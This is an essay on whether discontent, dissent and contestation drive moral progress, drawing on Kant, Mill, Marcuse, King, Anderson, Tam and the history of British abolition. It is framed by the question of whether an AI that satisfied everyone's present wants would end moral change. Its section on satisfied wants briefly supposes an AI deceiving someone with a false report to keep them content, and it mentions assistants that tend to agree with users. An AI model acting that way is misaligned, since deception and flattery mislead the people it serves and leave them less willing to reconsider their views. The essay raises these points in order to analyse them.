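# Discontent, dissent and contestation as causes of moral progress

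## What moral progress, dissent and contestation mean

Moral progress is moral improvement in a society's beliefs, practices or institutions. The usual examples are the abolition of slavery and votes for women. Both came after dissatisfied people had campaigned for decades against a majority that was comfortable with the way things were. This history is relevant to whether moral change would stop if artificial intelligence gave everyone what they now want.

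"What they now want" means the preferences people have today, before any reflection or change. Someone who has never thought about how farms keep hens has no preference about it. An AI could satisfy every preference that person has without changing how the hens are kept. In the past, somebody with a complaint might have changed that person's mind, but the worry is that nobody would have a complaint in a sufficiently comfortable world.

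### Moral progress, local and global

The definition above is about societies. The philosopher Frauke Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, starts with individuals instead, partly because it is easier to say what an individual believes and is responsible for. But she also explains why people tend to care about larger-scale change. A lone vegan in a big society will probably not alter the number of animals killed for food, and only a critical mass of vegans will. She adds that a change hardly counts as progress if it collapses as quickly as it came, but that progress need not be permanent, since a society can improve and later relapse.

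Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs or practices change first in moral progress. In Michele Moody-Adams's paradigm case, people first deepen their grasp of a concept such as justice, and then lawmakers, teachers, doctors and others build the new understanding into daily life. Julia Hermann replies, in *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* on the blog Justice Everywhere, that drafting laws and trying out policies is part of how a society reaches that understanding. She would reserve the term "moral progress proper" for cases where both beliefs and practices have improved. A looser definition, which accepts a change in either, is more useful for studying causes, because a parliament can change a law before most people change their minds, or long after, and the two changes may have different causes.

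Writers on the subject also distinguish local from global progress, and Albersmeier points out that they do so in two ways. Sometimes the difference is scale, with local progress being a shift in one community over a few years and global progress a trend across generations or the whole of history. Sometimes the difference is how much of morality has improved, so that local progress is an improvement in one respect, which may come with setbacks in others, and global progress is an improvement all things considered. The concept of sexual harassment, for instance, lets people recognise a wrong that earlier generations mostly overlooked, and it remains an advance even if someone occasionally makes a false accusation. Local progress in this second sense is enough for the question about AI. People can believe that ending slavery was an improvement without believing that the nineteenth century was,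 on balance, morally better than the eighteenth.

The question also does not depend on whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whom Albersmeier cites on this point, observe that the judgement "abolition was progress" is no more mysterious than "slavery was wrong". Anyone willing to make and defend the judgement about slavery can also make the one about progress, whatever they take moral judgements to be.

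### Discontent, dissent and contestation

Discontent is dissatisfaction with one's own situation or with the treatment of others. An intern who resents working without pay is discontented even if he never mentions it. Dissent is open disagreement with a prevailing norm or belief. The intern dissents if he says at a staff meeting that the firm should pay its interns. Contestation is collective action that challenges a norm and disrupts its normal operation. The interns engage in contestation if they all stay home on the day of a deadline. On a larger scale, contestation takes the form of petitions, boycotts, strikes, escapes and revolts.

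Discontent does not always lead to dissent, or dissent to contestation. People often keep a grievance to themselves, and sometimes they lack the words for it. In the consciousness-raising groups of the American women's movement, which began in 1969, women compared experiences that many of them had put down to personal failure. Terms such as "sexual harassment" and "marital rape" grew out of those conversations. Women were already unhappy with these practices, but it was hard to dissent from them before they had names.

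The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose work on slavery and its abolition is central to this debate, uses "contention" for what is here called "contestation". Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, quotes her description of it as "active, practical, mass resistance to the moral claims embodied in social institutions". Sociologists often mean something much broader. *The Meaning of Contention* (Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how different disciplines use the word, cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, for whom contention was any making of claims that bear on someone else's interests. His examples included chess matches and a family's quarrel over whether grandpa divided his inheritance fairly. "Contentious politics" is narrower, since it requires a government to be involved as claimant, target or third party. Contestation falls somewhere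 between these. It has to challenge a norm, which a chess match does not do, but it can do so without involving a government, as the interns do when they stay at home.

Contestation need not be violent, or even rude. *Contentious Politics* (Tilly and Tarrow, 2015) opens with the British campaign against slavery, whose members formed committees, placed newspaper advertisements, petitioned Parliament and organised what amounted to a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Tilly and Tarrow remark that the movement looks "decorous and even conservative" to modern eyes. How much the word "contestation" covers affects the argument. Some contestation will be easy to find behind almost any reform if a petition is enough, but a good deal harder to find if only mass disruption by the people who suffer the wrong counts, as Anderson's stronger statements suggest.

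Campaigns also need people to start them. In *Outsiders*, the sociologist Howard S. Becker (1963) wrote about the moral entrepreneur, a person or group that works to bring in a new moral rule. An employee who lobbies every firm in town to end unpaid internships is a moral entrepreneur, and so is one who lobbies them to forbid visible tattoos, because the term applies whether or not the rule is good. Becker applied the idea to the Marihuana Tax Act, the American federal law of 1937 against cannabis, which is not an obvious case of moral progress. He looked for the actor "whose initiative and enterprise overcame public apathy and indifference". Teaching notes on Becker's chapter about moral entrepreneurs also give the examples of the prohibitionists and Anthony Comstock, who crusaded against obscenity. These campaigners often had to overcome indifference more than opposition, which is relevant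 when considering a contented public.

### One's own lot and the treatment of others

The intern who wants to be paid is unhappy with his own situation. A colleague whose own pay is fine may be just as unhappy about the interns' lack of pay. If she gives money to their legal fund, she becomes what the sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, call a conscience constituent, a supporter of a movement who does not stand to gain personally from its success. They borrowed the phrase from Michael Harrington, who had used it of middle-class liberals with strong sympathies for underdog groups. They call people who merely believe in a movement's goals adherents, and those who also provide it with resources such as money or labour constituents. Their examples of outsiders whom earlier theories had neglected include Northern white liberals in the Southern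 civil rights movement.

One movement can contain both sorts of discontent in very unequal amounts. Tam raises this point against Anderson. The founders, petitioners and sugar boycotters of the British campaign were mostly white British nationals, so Tam calls it at best "a representation of slaves rather than a contention by slaves". Enslaved people's own resistance is a separate part of the history, and how much weight it deserves depends on the historical evidence. But Tam's point is enough to show that we can't infer that people in a movement were unhappy with their own lives just because a reform had a mass movement behind it.

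The two kinds of discontent can be hard to tell apart from outside. The notes on Becker's chapter also quote Joseph Gusfield's idea of a symbolic crusade, in which a cultural group uses moral reform to defend the prestige of its own way of life. Such a crusader talks about the welfare of others and may sincerely care about it, but is also discontented with his own standing. So a movement's stated reasons and its members' incomes are not enough to show which kind of discontent motivated them.

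### Three meanings of "satisfied wants"

"Satisfying everyone's wants" is ambiguous too, and the argument about AI looks quite different depending on which meaning one picks.

It can mean that people's material wants are met: they have food, housing, medical care, money and free time. This is probably what most people picture when they imagine an AI-driven abundance, but it may not make them less likely to dissent. McCarthy and Zald reason that most people rank donating to a movement well below food and shelter, so the whole sector of social movements "benefits from the satiation of other wants". On this view, people whose material wants are met have more money and time to give to causes, including other people's. McCarthy and Zald describe the underlying hypothesis as more of an orienting postulate than something directly testable, and it concerns resources, not motives, but it suggests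 that abundance could support dissent rather than quiet it.

It can also mean that people feel content, which often doesn't match how materially comfortable they are. A rich person can be miserable, and a poor one can be at peace because she has stopped wanting what she cannot have, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. People can also be content with their own lives but not with their society. McCarthy and Zald cite a 1965 study in which Hadley Cantril asked people in several countries to place themselves on a ladder according to how close they were to "the best possible life". Better-off people placed themselves higher, but when Cantril asked a similar question about the state of the nation, wealthy Americans were no more satisfied than poorer ones. A survey by Samuel Stouffer, published in 1955, found that wealthier Americans had the fewest personal worries but were more concerned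 than the poor with problems beyond their immediate experience. These surveys are good evidence that satisfaction with one's own life can differ from satisfaction with one's society. They are weak evidence about how often this happens, because they are old and the contrast comes from a single country.

Finally, it can mean that people's wishes about how others are treated come true. The salaried colleague wants the firm to pay its interns. Giving her a raise doesn't fulfil that wish, and neither does a false report that the firm has started paying them, although the report might make her feel content. Such wishes can also conflict. If her manager thinks that interns should work for nothing, as he once did, no pay policy gives both of them what they want. An AI that set out to satisfy everyone in this sense would therefore have to change somebody's mind, deceive somebody or leave somebody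 disappointed. Abundance does not help much here, because they are not disagreeing over something scarce.

### The argument

With these distinctions in hand, the argument that a satisfied world would stop improving morally has three premises:

1. Past moral progress required contestation.
2. Contestation required discontent.
3. Satisfying present wants removes discontent.

If all three are true, and if future progress has to come about the way past progress did, then a society in which AI satisfied everyone's present wants would lack something that moral progress needs. The condition about the future is an additional, nontrivial assumption. The conclusion is also limited to progress, since other kinds of moral change, such as drift or decline, could continue even if nobody was discontented.

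The argument is valid only if "discontent" keeps the same meaning throughout. Suppose a past movement was driven largely by the discontent of conscience constituents, and AI removes only people's discontent with their own material circumstances. The second and third premises could then both be true, but the conclusion would not follow.

In the premise about contestation, "required" may mean that a reform would never have happened without contestation, that it would have come later, or that it would have been worse. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, is concerned with the last possibility. She treats the labour systems that followed slavery as experiments in living, that is, trials of a social rule from whose results others can learn, and asks what difference it made that freed people could dispute the terms. The relevant evidence includes philosophical arguments about whether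 powerful people can correct their own moral errors by reflection, histories of particular reforms, statistical studies of how protest affects laws and votes, and experiments in which a small minority tries to change the view of a larger group. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of another of Anderson's lectures, notes that social movements can be reactionary and can fail, so choosing only histories of admired victories would bias the evidence toward the premise. The histories should also cover quiet reforms. Hermann allows that some of the changes through which societies learn about justice come from expediency and enlightened self-interest, and those changes are the place to look for progress without contestation.

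When McCarthy and Zald wrote, the leading theories among American sociologists held that discontent was a necessary condition of a social movement, if not a sufficient one. McCarthy and Zald doubted that discontent explained much. They were willing to assume that every society always contains enough of it to supply a movement, provided that the movement has organisation and resources, and they added that organisers can sometimes create it themselves. One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. A lobbying group set up by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised older people in support only after a bill was already before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining about their care. McCarthy and Zald grant that the elderly no doubt needed the money, but argue that the organisation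 did not grow directly out of that need.

This challenges the premise less than it may seem to. If discontent is always present, it cannot explain why movements flourish in one decade and not in another, but it might still be necessary for every movement. Studies of who joins movements, who pays for them and whether grievances predict either can show how much differences in discontent matter within the range found in real societies, but they are less able to show what would happen if discontent disappeared altogether.

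The same difficulty affects the premise that satisfying present wants removes discontent. Researchers can survey people to see whether those who are more satisfied protest less often, and can follow people whose circumstances have improved. Studies of AI systems and their users can test something closer to the scenario, such as whether an assistant that tends to agree with people leaves them less willing to reconsider their views or hear an objection. But all of this evidence comes from people who have only some of what they want, and no survey can directly check whether it extends to people who have everything they want, as the scenario supposes.

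## Philosophical arguments that moral progress needs conflict

Philosophers have given two different reasons for thinking that moral progress needs conflict, and someone could accept either without the other. Some argue that a contented population stops developing, or at least stops objecting, which supports the premise that satisfied people lose the discontent that drives change. Others argue that power affects people's beliefs, so that those who benefit from an unjust rule go on thinking it just until those who suffer under it make them stop. This supports the premise that progress requires contestation.

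### Contentment and stagnation

Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), described people as having an "unsocial sociability". They want company, because they feel more fully human in society than alone. But each also wants everything to go his own way, and expects the others to resist. This resistance rouses them from laziness. Vanity, greed and love of power drive each person to win a rank among neighbours he can neither stand nor leave. The rivalry develops their talents, then their taste, and in time can turn a crude natural sense of right and wrong into definite principles. Without this rivalry, Kant thought, people would live in "concord, contentment, and mutual affection", like shepherds in Arcadia, the idyllic countryside of classical poetry, but their talents would stay hidden and their lives would be worth hardly more than those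 of their sheep.

Kant's argument resembles the worry about a satisfied world, but it rests on a premise that few people now accept, that nature has purposes. His essay opens with the thesis that all of a creature's natural capacities are destined to develop fully. Since human capacities would not develop in Arcadia, he infers that nature "wills discord". Without the premise about purposes, the argument leaves only an empirical conjecture that people develop their talents less when nobody opposes them. Kant supports this conjecture mainly by comparing people to trees, which grow tall and straight in a forest because they compete for light, and crooked when they stand alone.

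Even if Kant's conjecture is true, it is mostly about talent, which he kept apart from morality. He thought his contemporaries were perhaps too civilised already but still a long way from being moral. The conflict he has in mind is also a contest for status among people who each want to be on top. An Arcadia with sports leagues and jealous poets could have plenty of that conflict without anyone needing to protest against an injustice.

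John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) comes closer to the case of an AI that looks after everyone. Mill rejects the old saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Such a despot, he says, would need detailed and correct information about every branch of administration in every district, which is more than any human being could manage. He then supposes that such a despot exists and that the country has good laws, fair courts and light taxes. Even then, Mill argues, the country would end up with one ruler of superhuman energy running everything, and "a mentally passive people".

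Mill argues that very few people think hard about something unless their thinking might have a practical effect. The subjects of a despot have no say in public affairs, so they stop thinking about them. They also stop caring about their country, because people come to care about things by doing something for them. They are left with private concerns, which are their material interests and, once the government has provided for those, amusement. Mill therefore thinks a good despotism is worse than a bad one in any reasonably advanced country. He suggests that the Romans might have had the spirit to rebel against Tiberius if nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus had not softened them first.

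He also considers a compromise, in which the despot allows a free press and lets towns run their own affairs. People would then form opinions, and sooner or later a majority would disagree with the ruler. The despot would have to either suppress them or give way and stop being a despot. Educating the people leads to the same problem, because educated people come to want to control their own actions.

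Later in the chapter Mill makes a bolder claim, that "improvement in human affairs is wholly the work of the uncontented characters", but he argues for it less well. Much of his support consists of national stereotypes. He ranks "Orientals" as the most envious people on earth, puts some southern Europeans next, and treats the "self-helping and struggling Anglo-Saxons" as the model. He also more or less withdraws the word "wholly" when he describes the contentment he admires. It belongs to people who are indifferent to their own outward circumstances but strive to become better, or at least have "a disinterested zeal to benefit others". Such people are content with their own lot but discontented with other people's, as a well-paid employee might be when supporting unpaid interns.

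Mill's argument against a good despot is mainly about who decides, and only secondarily about comfort. He thought that Englishmen who served on juries and in parish offices learned to weigh interests other than their own, and nothing in his reasoning implies that they would have learned less if they had been richer. His objection would apply to an AI that governed people well, even if many of them stayed unhappy, but mostly not to one that gave them everything they wanted for themselves and left them to argue over the laws. It is hard to say how much to fear being governed by an AI, since Mill's evidence that people decline under a good despot is a sweeping appeal to the history of Greece and Rome.

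In *One-Dimensional Man*, Herbert Marcuse (1964) worried that satisfaction weakens opposition. When living standards rise, he wrote, refusing to conform to the system "appears to be socially useless". A society that meets its members' needs can plausibly ask them to accept its institutions and disagree only about policy. People who oppose the system also lose money and career prospects. Differences between workers and bosses become less visible because they watch the same television programmes and visit the same resorts, even though the bosses still give the orders.

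He then distinguishes true needs from false ones. Particular social interests impose false needs on people, and these needs keep toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice going. He includes most of the prevailing wishes to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements recommend. Satisfying false needs can be very pleasant, but it leaves people less able to notice what is wrong with their society. He calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness".

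Marcuse admits that no tribunal could have the right to decide which needs are false. Individuals must decide for themselves, but their answers count only once they are free from indoctrination, and satisfying their present needs helps keep them unfree. He recognises this circularity but does not resolve it. It also makes his thesis very hard to test. A woman's statement that she is happy with her car and her split-level house is not evidence against it. Protest apparently isn't either. American students from comfortable homes were demonstrating in large numbers within a few years of the book's appearance, but he had allowed all along that forces existed which might break the containment.

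Marcuse did not oppose abundance, though. He thought that the needs for food, clothing and housing had an unqualified claim to satisfaction, and that freeing people from having to earn a living would be among civilisation's greatest achievements. He worried that the existing order shapes the wants it then satisfies. The worry therefore applies most strongly to a system that satisfies people's present wants regardless of where they came from.

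Martin Luther King wrote *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) in reply to white clergymen who had urged people protesting segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, to negotiate instead of marching. King answered that the purpose of marching was to bring about negotiation. He argued that nonviolent direct action creates a crisis that forces a community to face an issue it has always refused to negotiate. He compared this to the way Socrates created tension in people's minds to free them from half-truths. He also criticized white moderates for preferring a negative peace, in which there is no tension, to a positive peace, in which there is justice.

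King's distinction between negative peace (the absence of tension) and positive peace (the presence of justice) is sound, because a town can be quiet and unjust. But it does not follow that achieving justice always requires tension. King argued for direct action because Birmingham's leaders would not otherwise negotiate, and he insisted that the protesters only brought existing tension to the surface. Such hidden tension can disappear because people stop wronging one another, in which case his argument does not apply. It can also disappear because the people being wronged stop minding, which leaves a negative peace that nobody will disturb.

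### Anderson on power and bias

Elizabeth Anderson's argument for conflict starts from the problem that if we judge past changes by today's values, the changes that led to those values are bound to look like progress. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) proposes judging the process of change instead. If a society changes its norms through learning, either by reducing bias or by trying out a different way of living, we have some reason to think the new norms are better. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she compares reducing bias to using double-blind trials in medicine, which guard against wishful thinking and so justify more confidence in a result, though they don't guarantee that it is true.

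She is most concerned about the bias that comes from power. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, she thinks people who can simply enforce what they want find it extremely hard to tell it apart from what is right. They bend the facts or the principle until the obligation no longer applies to them, often without noticing.

One of Tam's examples is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery. Condorcet held that women should have equal rights at once, since every day of delay violated their rights. He agreed that slavery violated the rights of slaves, yet he proposed to free them over decades. According to Tam, he argued that slaves freed immediately would form mobs and take revenge, that the plantation economy would collapse, and that masters could meanwhile teach slaves to use freedom responsibly. He trusted the masters to do this even though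 he knew of their rapes, robberies and murders.

The comparison is clever because the thinker and the principle are the same in both cases, but it fits awkwardly with the idea that power was the source of the bias. Condorcet's society gave men like him power over women, yet he demanded immediate equality for women. The more obvious difference between the cases is that he knew many women and lived an ocean away from the plantations. On Tam's account, Anderson blames Condorcet's isolation as well as his privilege, and isolation may well explain more. If so, better information, or a few long conversations with people who had been slaves, could perhaps have corrected him without a revolt.

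Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, sees little in the American debate over slavery to suggest that argument could have brought moral progress without conflict. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, that one should treat others as one would wish to be treated, and to the equality of all people before God. These principles settled little, because defenders of slavery disputed how they applied to the actual world. Table-turning, which asks the master to imagine being the slave, was no more effective. A master who believed that slaves were dependent by nature could imagine being so himself and conclude that he would want a kind master. Reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together, did not clearly favour white abolitionists either, because they shared too many authoritarian, biblical and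 racist premises with their opponents.

This is convincing about slaveholders but less convincing about everyone else. An argument can persuade none of the people who profit from a practice and still persuade bystanders, who may then vote, petition or refuse to buy slave-grown sugar.

Slaveholders also claimed that their slaves were content, and better off than Northern workers, whom employers laid off in recessions. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. Slaves who stayed broke tools, left without a pass, or killed and roasted one of the owner's pigs. She interprets every such act as saying "I don't accept this regime."

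People's refusal to accept a rule carries special weight for Anderson because she is a contractualist. She thinks the principles of right and wrong are the ones people could will together, so mass refusal by those who live under a rule is direct evidence against it. People with other moral theories can use this evidence too. A utilitarian can take slaves' refusal as evidence that they expected to be better off elsewhere, but could in principle have learned this by asking them.

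However, people's refusal to accept something does not always show that it is wrong. Slaveholders refused to accept abolition, and Southern states seceded to protect slavery, but this should not count as evidence that abolition was wrong. Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, faces a similar difficulty when Cushing remarks that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, uses the techniques that British abolitionists invented.

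She suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power, meaning that it counteracts the biases of the powerful. She has a mixed view of the Tea Party, a conservative populist movement of the time. She likes its anger at crony capitalism but thinks its members listened to too narrow a range of sources. To apply this test, an observer already needs a view about who is powerful and which sources are reliable, both of which are often in dispute.

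Refusing a rule achieves little if the powerful can ignore the refusal. Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that defenders of segregation were happy to set aside a table and let people talk forever. Bus boycotts, strikes and blocked streets stopped them from carrying on as usual and forced them to respond to the people making the claim. In a passage that Tam quotes, she goes further, saying that the powerful won't really listen "until they no longer have the power to routinely enforce their desires". She adds that the oppressed must take part themselves, because their conduct shows things that an advocate cannot show for them. White abolitionists tended to dwell on cruelty and ask for pity, while black abolitionists demanded political and legal rights. Black soldiers made it harder to claim that black people were unfit for freedom.

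But disruption can change what people do without changing what they believe. In Anderson's account, Northern businesses pressed the Southern branches of department stores to desegregate because televised violence was bad for business. This is leverage, the power to impose losses by refusing to cooperate, and it can work just as well for a bad cause. Why the stores gave in may not matter to a reformer, but it matters to Anderson's argument because she treats learning as the mark of progress, and a shopkeeper who yields to a boycott has not necessarily learned anything about justice.

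People may learn something about a new rule after living with it for a while. Experiments in living allow this, and Anderson thinks deliberation is a poor substitute for them, since people often weigh an important decision with all the information they can get and still regret it. She trusts judgements about imaginary cases even less, because nobody expects to face them. Her example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about abortion, in which seeds that grow into people drift in through a torn window screen and take root in the carpet. Anderson objects that if human beings reproduced that way, society would be so different that we have no idea which moral rules would make sense. A real trial, such as the systems of free labour that followed slavery, shows what living under a rule is like. Anderson argues that a trial is more likely to correct bias when everyone affected can help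 set it up and interpret the results.

Such trials do not obviously need conflict. A firm can try a four-day week, or a town can close its centre to cars, without any prior disruption. Medical researchers also remove bias by designing their trials well, which does not require conflict with patients. Anderson could reply that powerful people will not run, or honestly interpret, an experiment that threatens their position. This seems right for slavery, but it is less clear for practices from which the powerful gain little.

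### New concepts for old wrongs

Slaves knew without being told that slavery was bad for them, but other wrongs are harder to recognise, even for the people who suffer them. Protest groups have helped people recognise these wrongs, as well as applying pressure. The standard example is women's consciousness-raising groups, which the feminist group Redstockings introduced in 1969 using methods and contacts from the civil rights movement.

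As the women shared more stories about work at the meetings, they could see a pattern in who was responsible, in what circumstances, and why he got away with it. Once the pattern had a name, "sexual harassment", people who had never attended a meeting could use it to recognise further cases, criticise them and write rules against them. The name also helped women sort out their own feelings, by showing them that they had reason to be angry at the boss rather than to doubt themselves. In surveys of American federal employees between 1980 and 1994, about 40 per cent of women reported experiencing sexual harassment.

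A person can firmly oppose domination without knowing that a manager's "flirting" is an instance of it, what it does to women's careers, or why they keep quiet. This is a reason to doubt the objection that the groups merely applied an old concept, unjust domination, to new cases. The #MeToo campaign of 2017 looks more like an application of an existing concept. The concept of sexual harassment was decades old by then, and the about 4.7 million Facebook users who joined the discussion within a day mostly showed how often it applied.

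In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams argues that progressive movements from abolitionism to Black Lives Matter have been "wellsprings of constructive moral inquiry", and that philosophers who want to understand justice should study them. In earlier work she held that the moral insights people need are usually already available, but that people avoid them through "affected ignorance", a wilful refusal to acknowledge what they could and should know. A movement can help in such cases by making the wrong harder to ignore. But if people lack the concept needed to recognise a wrong, a well-meaning majority may miss it as easily as a selfish one, and someone must first develop that concept.

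The consciousness-raising groups are better evidence that discontent matters than that contestation does, since the meetings themselves disrupted nothing. They also show a problem with using people's present wants as a guide. A typist in 1965 might have wanted her boss to leave her alone, or a different job, but she could hardly have wanted a policy on sexual harassment. Finding her a different job would have given her what she wanted without changing the office for the next typist.

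New moral concepts do not always come from protest groups. Two academic philosophers, Peter Singer and Miranda Fricker, provide examples. Singer popularised "speciesism", for discrimination on the basis of species, and Fricker introduced "epistemic injustice", for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers, such as disbelieving a witness because of her accent. Both concepts owe something to earlier movements against racism and sexism, but neither depended on the victims of these wrongs organising first.

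### Did conflict only help?

In her 2015 paper, Anderson studies one change in moral belief, about slavery in the United States, and concludes that contentious politics "is needed" to make people at all levels of society reason properly. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one case. She has also written about Britain, the societies that emerged from slavery, and the civil rights movement, but these cases are closely related and all include admired advances. She does not compare them with quiet reforms or failed movements.

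Gay rights is a more independent case, and it fits Anderson's theory only in part. In her interview with Cushing, she gives much of the credit to a deliberate strategy of coming out. Gay people already had loving, cooperative relationships with relatives, colleagues and neighbours, so they were coming out to people who knew and trusted them. She and Cushing recall the Supreme Court justice Lewis Powell, who told a trusted clerk, who was gay, that he knew no gay people. The gay rights movement also used confrontation, but the mechanism Anderson singles out works through trust and affection, and would work less well between people who had spent years disrupting each other's lives.

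Even a long list of cases in which conflict helped would not show that it was necessary. Anderson's reasoning best supports the claim that people who hold unaccountable power over others and gain from it are unlikely to give it up, or even to see why they should, until somebody puts pressure on them. This claim is plausible, and it matters because such power has been common. But it has little bearing on wrongs that persist through habit or ignorance and benefit hardly anyone. Anderson also holds that the oppressed must take part in the struggle themselves. If this were true in every case, wrongs against infants and animals could never be put right, because they cannot take part.

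Tam thinks that the theory misdescribes even one of Anderson's central examples. She argues that most of the British public already believed slavery was wrong before the campaign began, but tolerated the slave trade because of a social norm. People follow many norms, such as wearing black to a funeral, simply because their group does, and don't feel free to weigh the alternatives. Tam's other example is foot-binding in China, which many parents continued even though they knew it was cruel and the law forbade it. Correcting people's moral beliefs does little in such cases because the beliefs are already right. People need a reason to think that "we" no longer do this sort of thing, and British campaigners supplied one by appealing to national honour. On this account a movement still has an important role, but it need not be a movement of the people who suffer the wrong.

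### Reasoning and other routes to progress

The main rival view is that moral progress comes from better reasoning. Tam names Singer as a proponent. In *The Expanding Circle*, first published in 1981, Singer describes how reasoning can carry people further than they meant to go. When members of a group quarrel over food, nobody can justify taking the largest share by saying he would enjoy it. He has to give a reason the others could accept, which means treating his own interests as counting no more than theirs. But then someone can ask why the group's interests should count for more than another group's, and it is hard to find a good answer. By repeating the question, people can extend their concern from the tribe to the nation, then to humanity and eventually to animals.

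*A genealogy of emancipatory values* (Smyth 2020) reports that Michael Huemer takes the rise of liberal and egalitarian values as evidence for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Jeroen Hopster replies that theories without such truths can explain the trend just as well. Smyth complains that neither of them consults the historians who have studied it. The trend does not show whether reasoning or conflict produced it, because values would also become more egalitarian if excluded groups won inclusion through conflict, one after another.

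Smyth doubts that the ideas of intellectuals explain much. Histories of torture often credit Cesare Beccaria, the Italian aristocrat whose book against it appeared in 1764. But Sweden had abolished torture in 1734 and Prussia in 1740, reforms that Beccaria's book mentions, and French courts had been restricting it since the middle of the century. Following the historian Hans Joas, Smyth concludes that Beccaria was expressing a deeper change already under way.

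This is a good reason not to give philosophers too much credit, but the same example also counts against the view that the powerful reform only under pressure. Frederick II of Prussia, an absolute monarch, restricted torture within days of coming to the throne, and no movement of tortured prisoners had forced him to. Mill accepted that such rulers exist but thought them rare, reckoning that for every despot who now and then reforms an abuse, there are ninety-nine who only create them. Still, one case is enough to show that reform does not always require contestation by the victims, even if contestation is the safer thing to rely on.

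Reasoning and conflict also overlap more than the dispute suggests. The process Singer describes begins with a quarrel in which somebody demands a justification. Without that demand, people would have no occasion to produce impartial reasons, let alone extend them to outsiders. Abolitionists also filled their petitions and pamphlets with arguments. Reasoning seems to require dissent but not mass disruption, and the dissenter may be perfectly comfortable.

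These two are not the only possible causes. Philosophers whom Tam cites have stressed emotion, imagination and attention to the context in which people deliberate, and she adds appeals to a group's honour. Other writers attribute much of moral progress to rising security. In a 2021 survey of philosophical work on moral progress, Hanno Sauer and colleagues also discuss several types of progress, including the creation of new concepts, and there is no reason to expect all of them to have the same cause. A satisfied society might still progress in some of these ways but not in others. Its members could still extend Singer's argument from one group to the next, or feel ashamed of what their country does. It is harder to see how they would hold a consciousness-raising meeting, which depends on someone having a complaint.

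## The abolition of slavery as a case study

Anderson and Tam both rely on the history of British abolition but disagree about who achieved it. Abolition took about fifty years. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the West Indies, and in 1838 ended the forced "apprenticeship" that had replaced slavery there. Different people were discontented at different stages, and some of the discontent that helped the cause had little to do with slavery.

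### From Quaker dissent to the Act of 1807

By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery was immoral, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). Yet hardly anyone tried to stop it before the 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book on the origins of the British campaign, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes this gap between disapproval and action as normal. People hear about something terrible, agree that it is terrible and go on with their day. He thinks the people who do act are the ones who need explaining.

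Quakers were the first to act, though they had owned slaves since arriving in America. They had no official theology, made more room for dissenters than other churches did, and were hostile to violence, without which nobody could run a plantation. Teaching material from The Open University credits John Woolman and his fellow Quakers with the first organised and principled critique of slavery in Britain. Purists argued that owning people was un-Quaker, and giving up one's slaves became a test of being a good member. At first, Brown says, they were mostly concerned with the purity of their own community. Their dissent stayed within a small group and hardly disturbed anyone outside it.

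The American Revolution turned slavery into a public issue. American patriots blamed British merchants for it, and the British blamed American planters. Brown thinks this quarrel ended a silence about slavery that had suited everyone except the slaves. Many people saw the loss of the colonies in 1783 as a punishment from God. A Quaker pamphlet from that year reads, "can it be expected that this great iniquity will go unpunished?"

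In 1787 a small group, most of them Quakers, founded the London Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Quakers, Methodists, Baptists and other Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters, supplied nearly all the movement's money and organisation, but they let more conservative Anglicans speak for it. Thomas Clarkson travelled the country gathering evidence, and William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave living in England, published a widely read autobiography in 1789. Campaigners also circulated a diagram of the slave ship Brookes with 454 people packed into its hold. Brown says such material made people look at something they already knew about but preferred not to think about.

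Petitions show how fast support for abolition grew. In 1788 Parliament received 102 petitions against the slave trade, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 it received 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to slightly less than a fifth of the adult male population. More people had signed than had voted for the Parliament that received them. In 1791 William Fox published a pamphlet urging readers to give up West Indian sugar and rum. Clarkson later estimated that 300,000 people had stopped using sugar, though this was a campaigner's rough guess based on what he heard in the towns he visited. The boycott gave people without a vote, including women, a way to oppose the trade.

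The campaign also changed some minds. John Newton, a devout man, had no scruples about the slave trade while he worked in it. According to the University of Bath, he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. So although Tam is probably right that most of the public already thought slavery was wrong, some of the people closest to it had to be persuaded.

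The campaigners were conscience constituents, since they had nothing material to gain, but few of them were content with their own lives. Kaufmann and Pape stress the Dissenters' grievances at home. The law made Dissenters pay tithes to the Church of England and marry in its chapels, and kept them out of the universities and many public offices. They came to see planters, aristocrats and bishops as one corrupt power, and the Church did own two slave plantations in Barbados. Clarkson, according to Brown, wanted to make a name for himself. The Quaker Anthony Benezet is the only opponent of slavery Brown can think of for whom opposing it mattered more than any other purpose. These motives don't make the campaigners insincere. But if Parliament had given Dissenters equal rights in 1780, they would have pitied the slaves with as much reason and had less reason to see slave owners as their own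 enemies.

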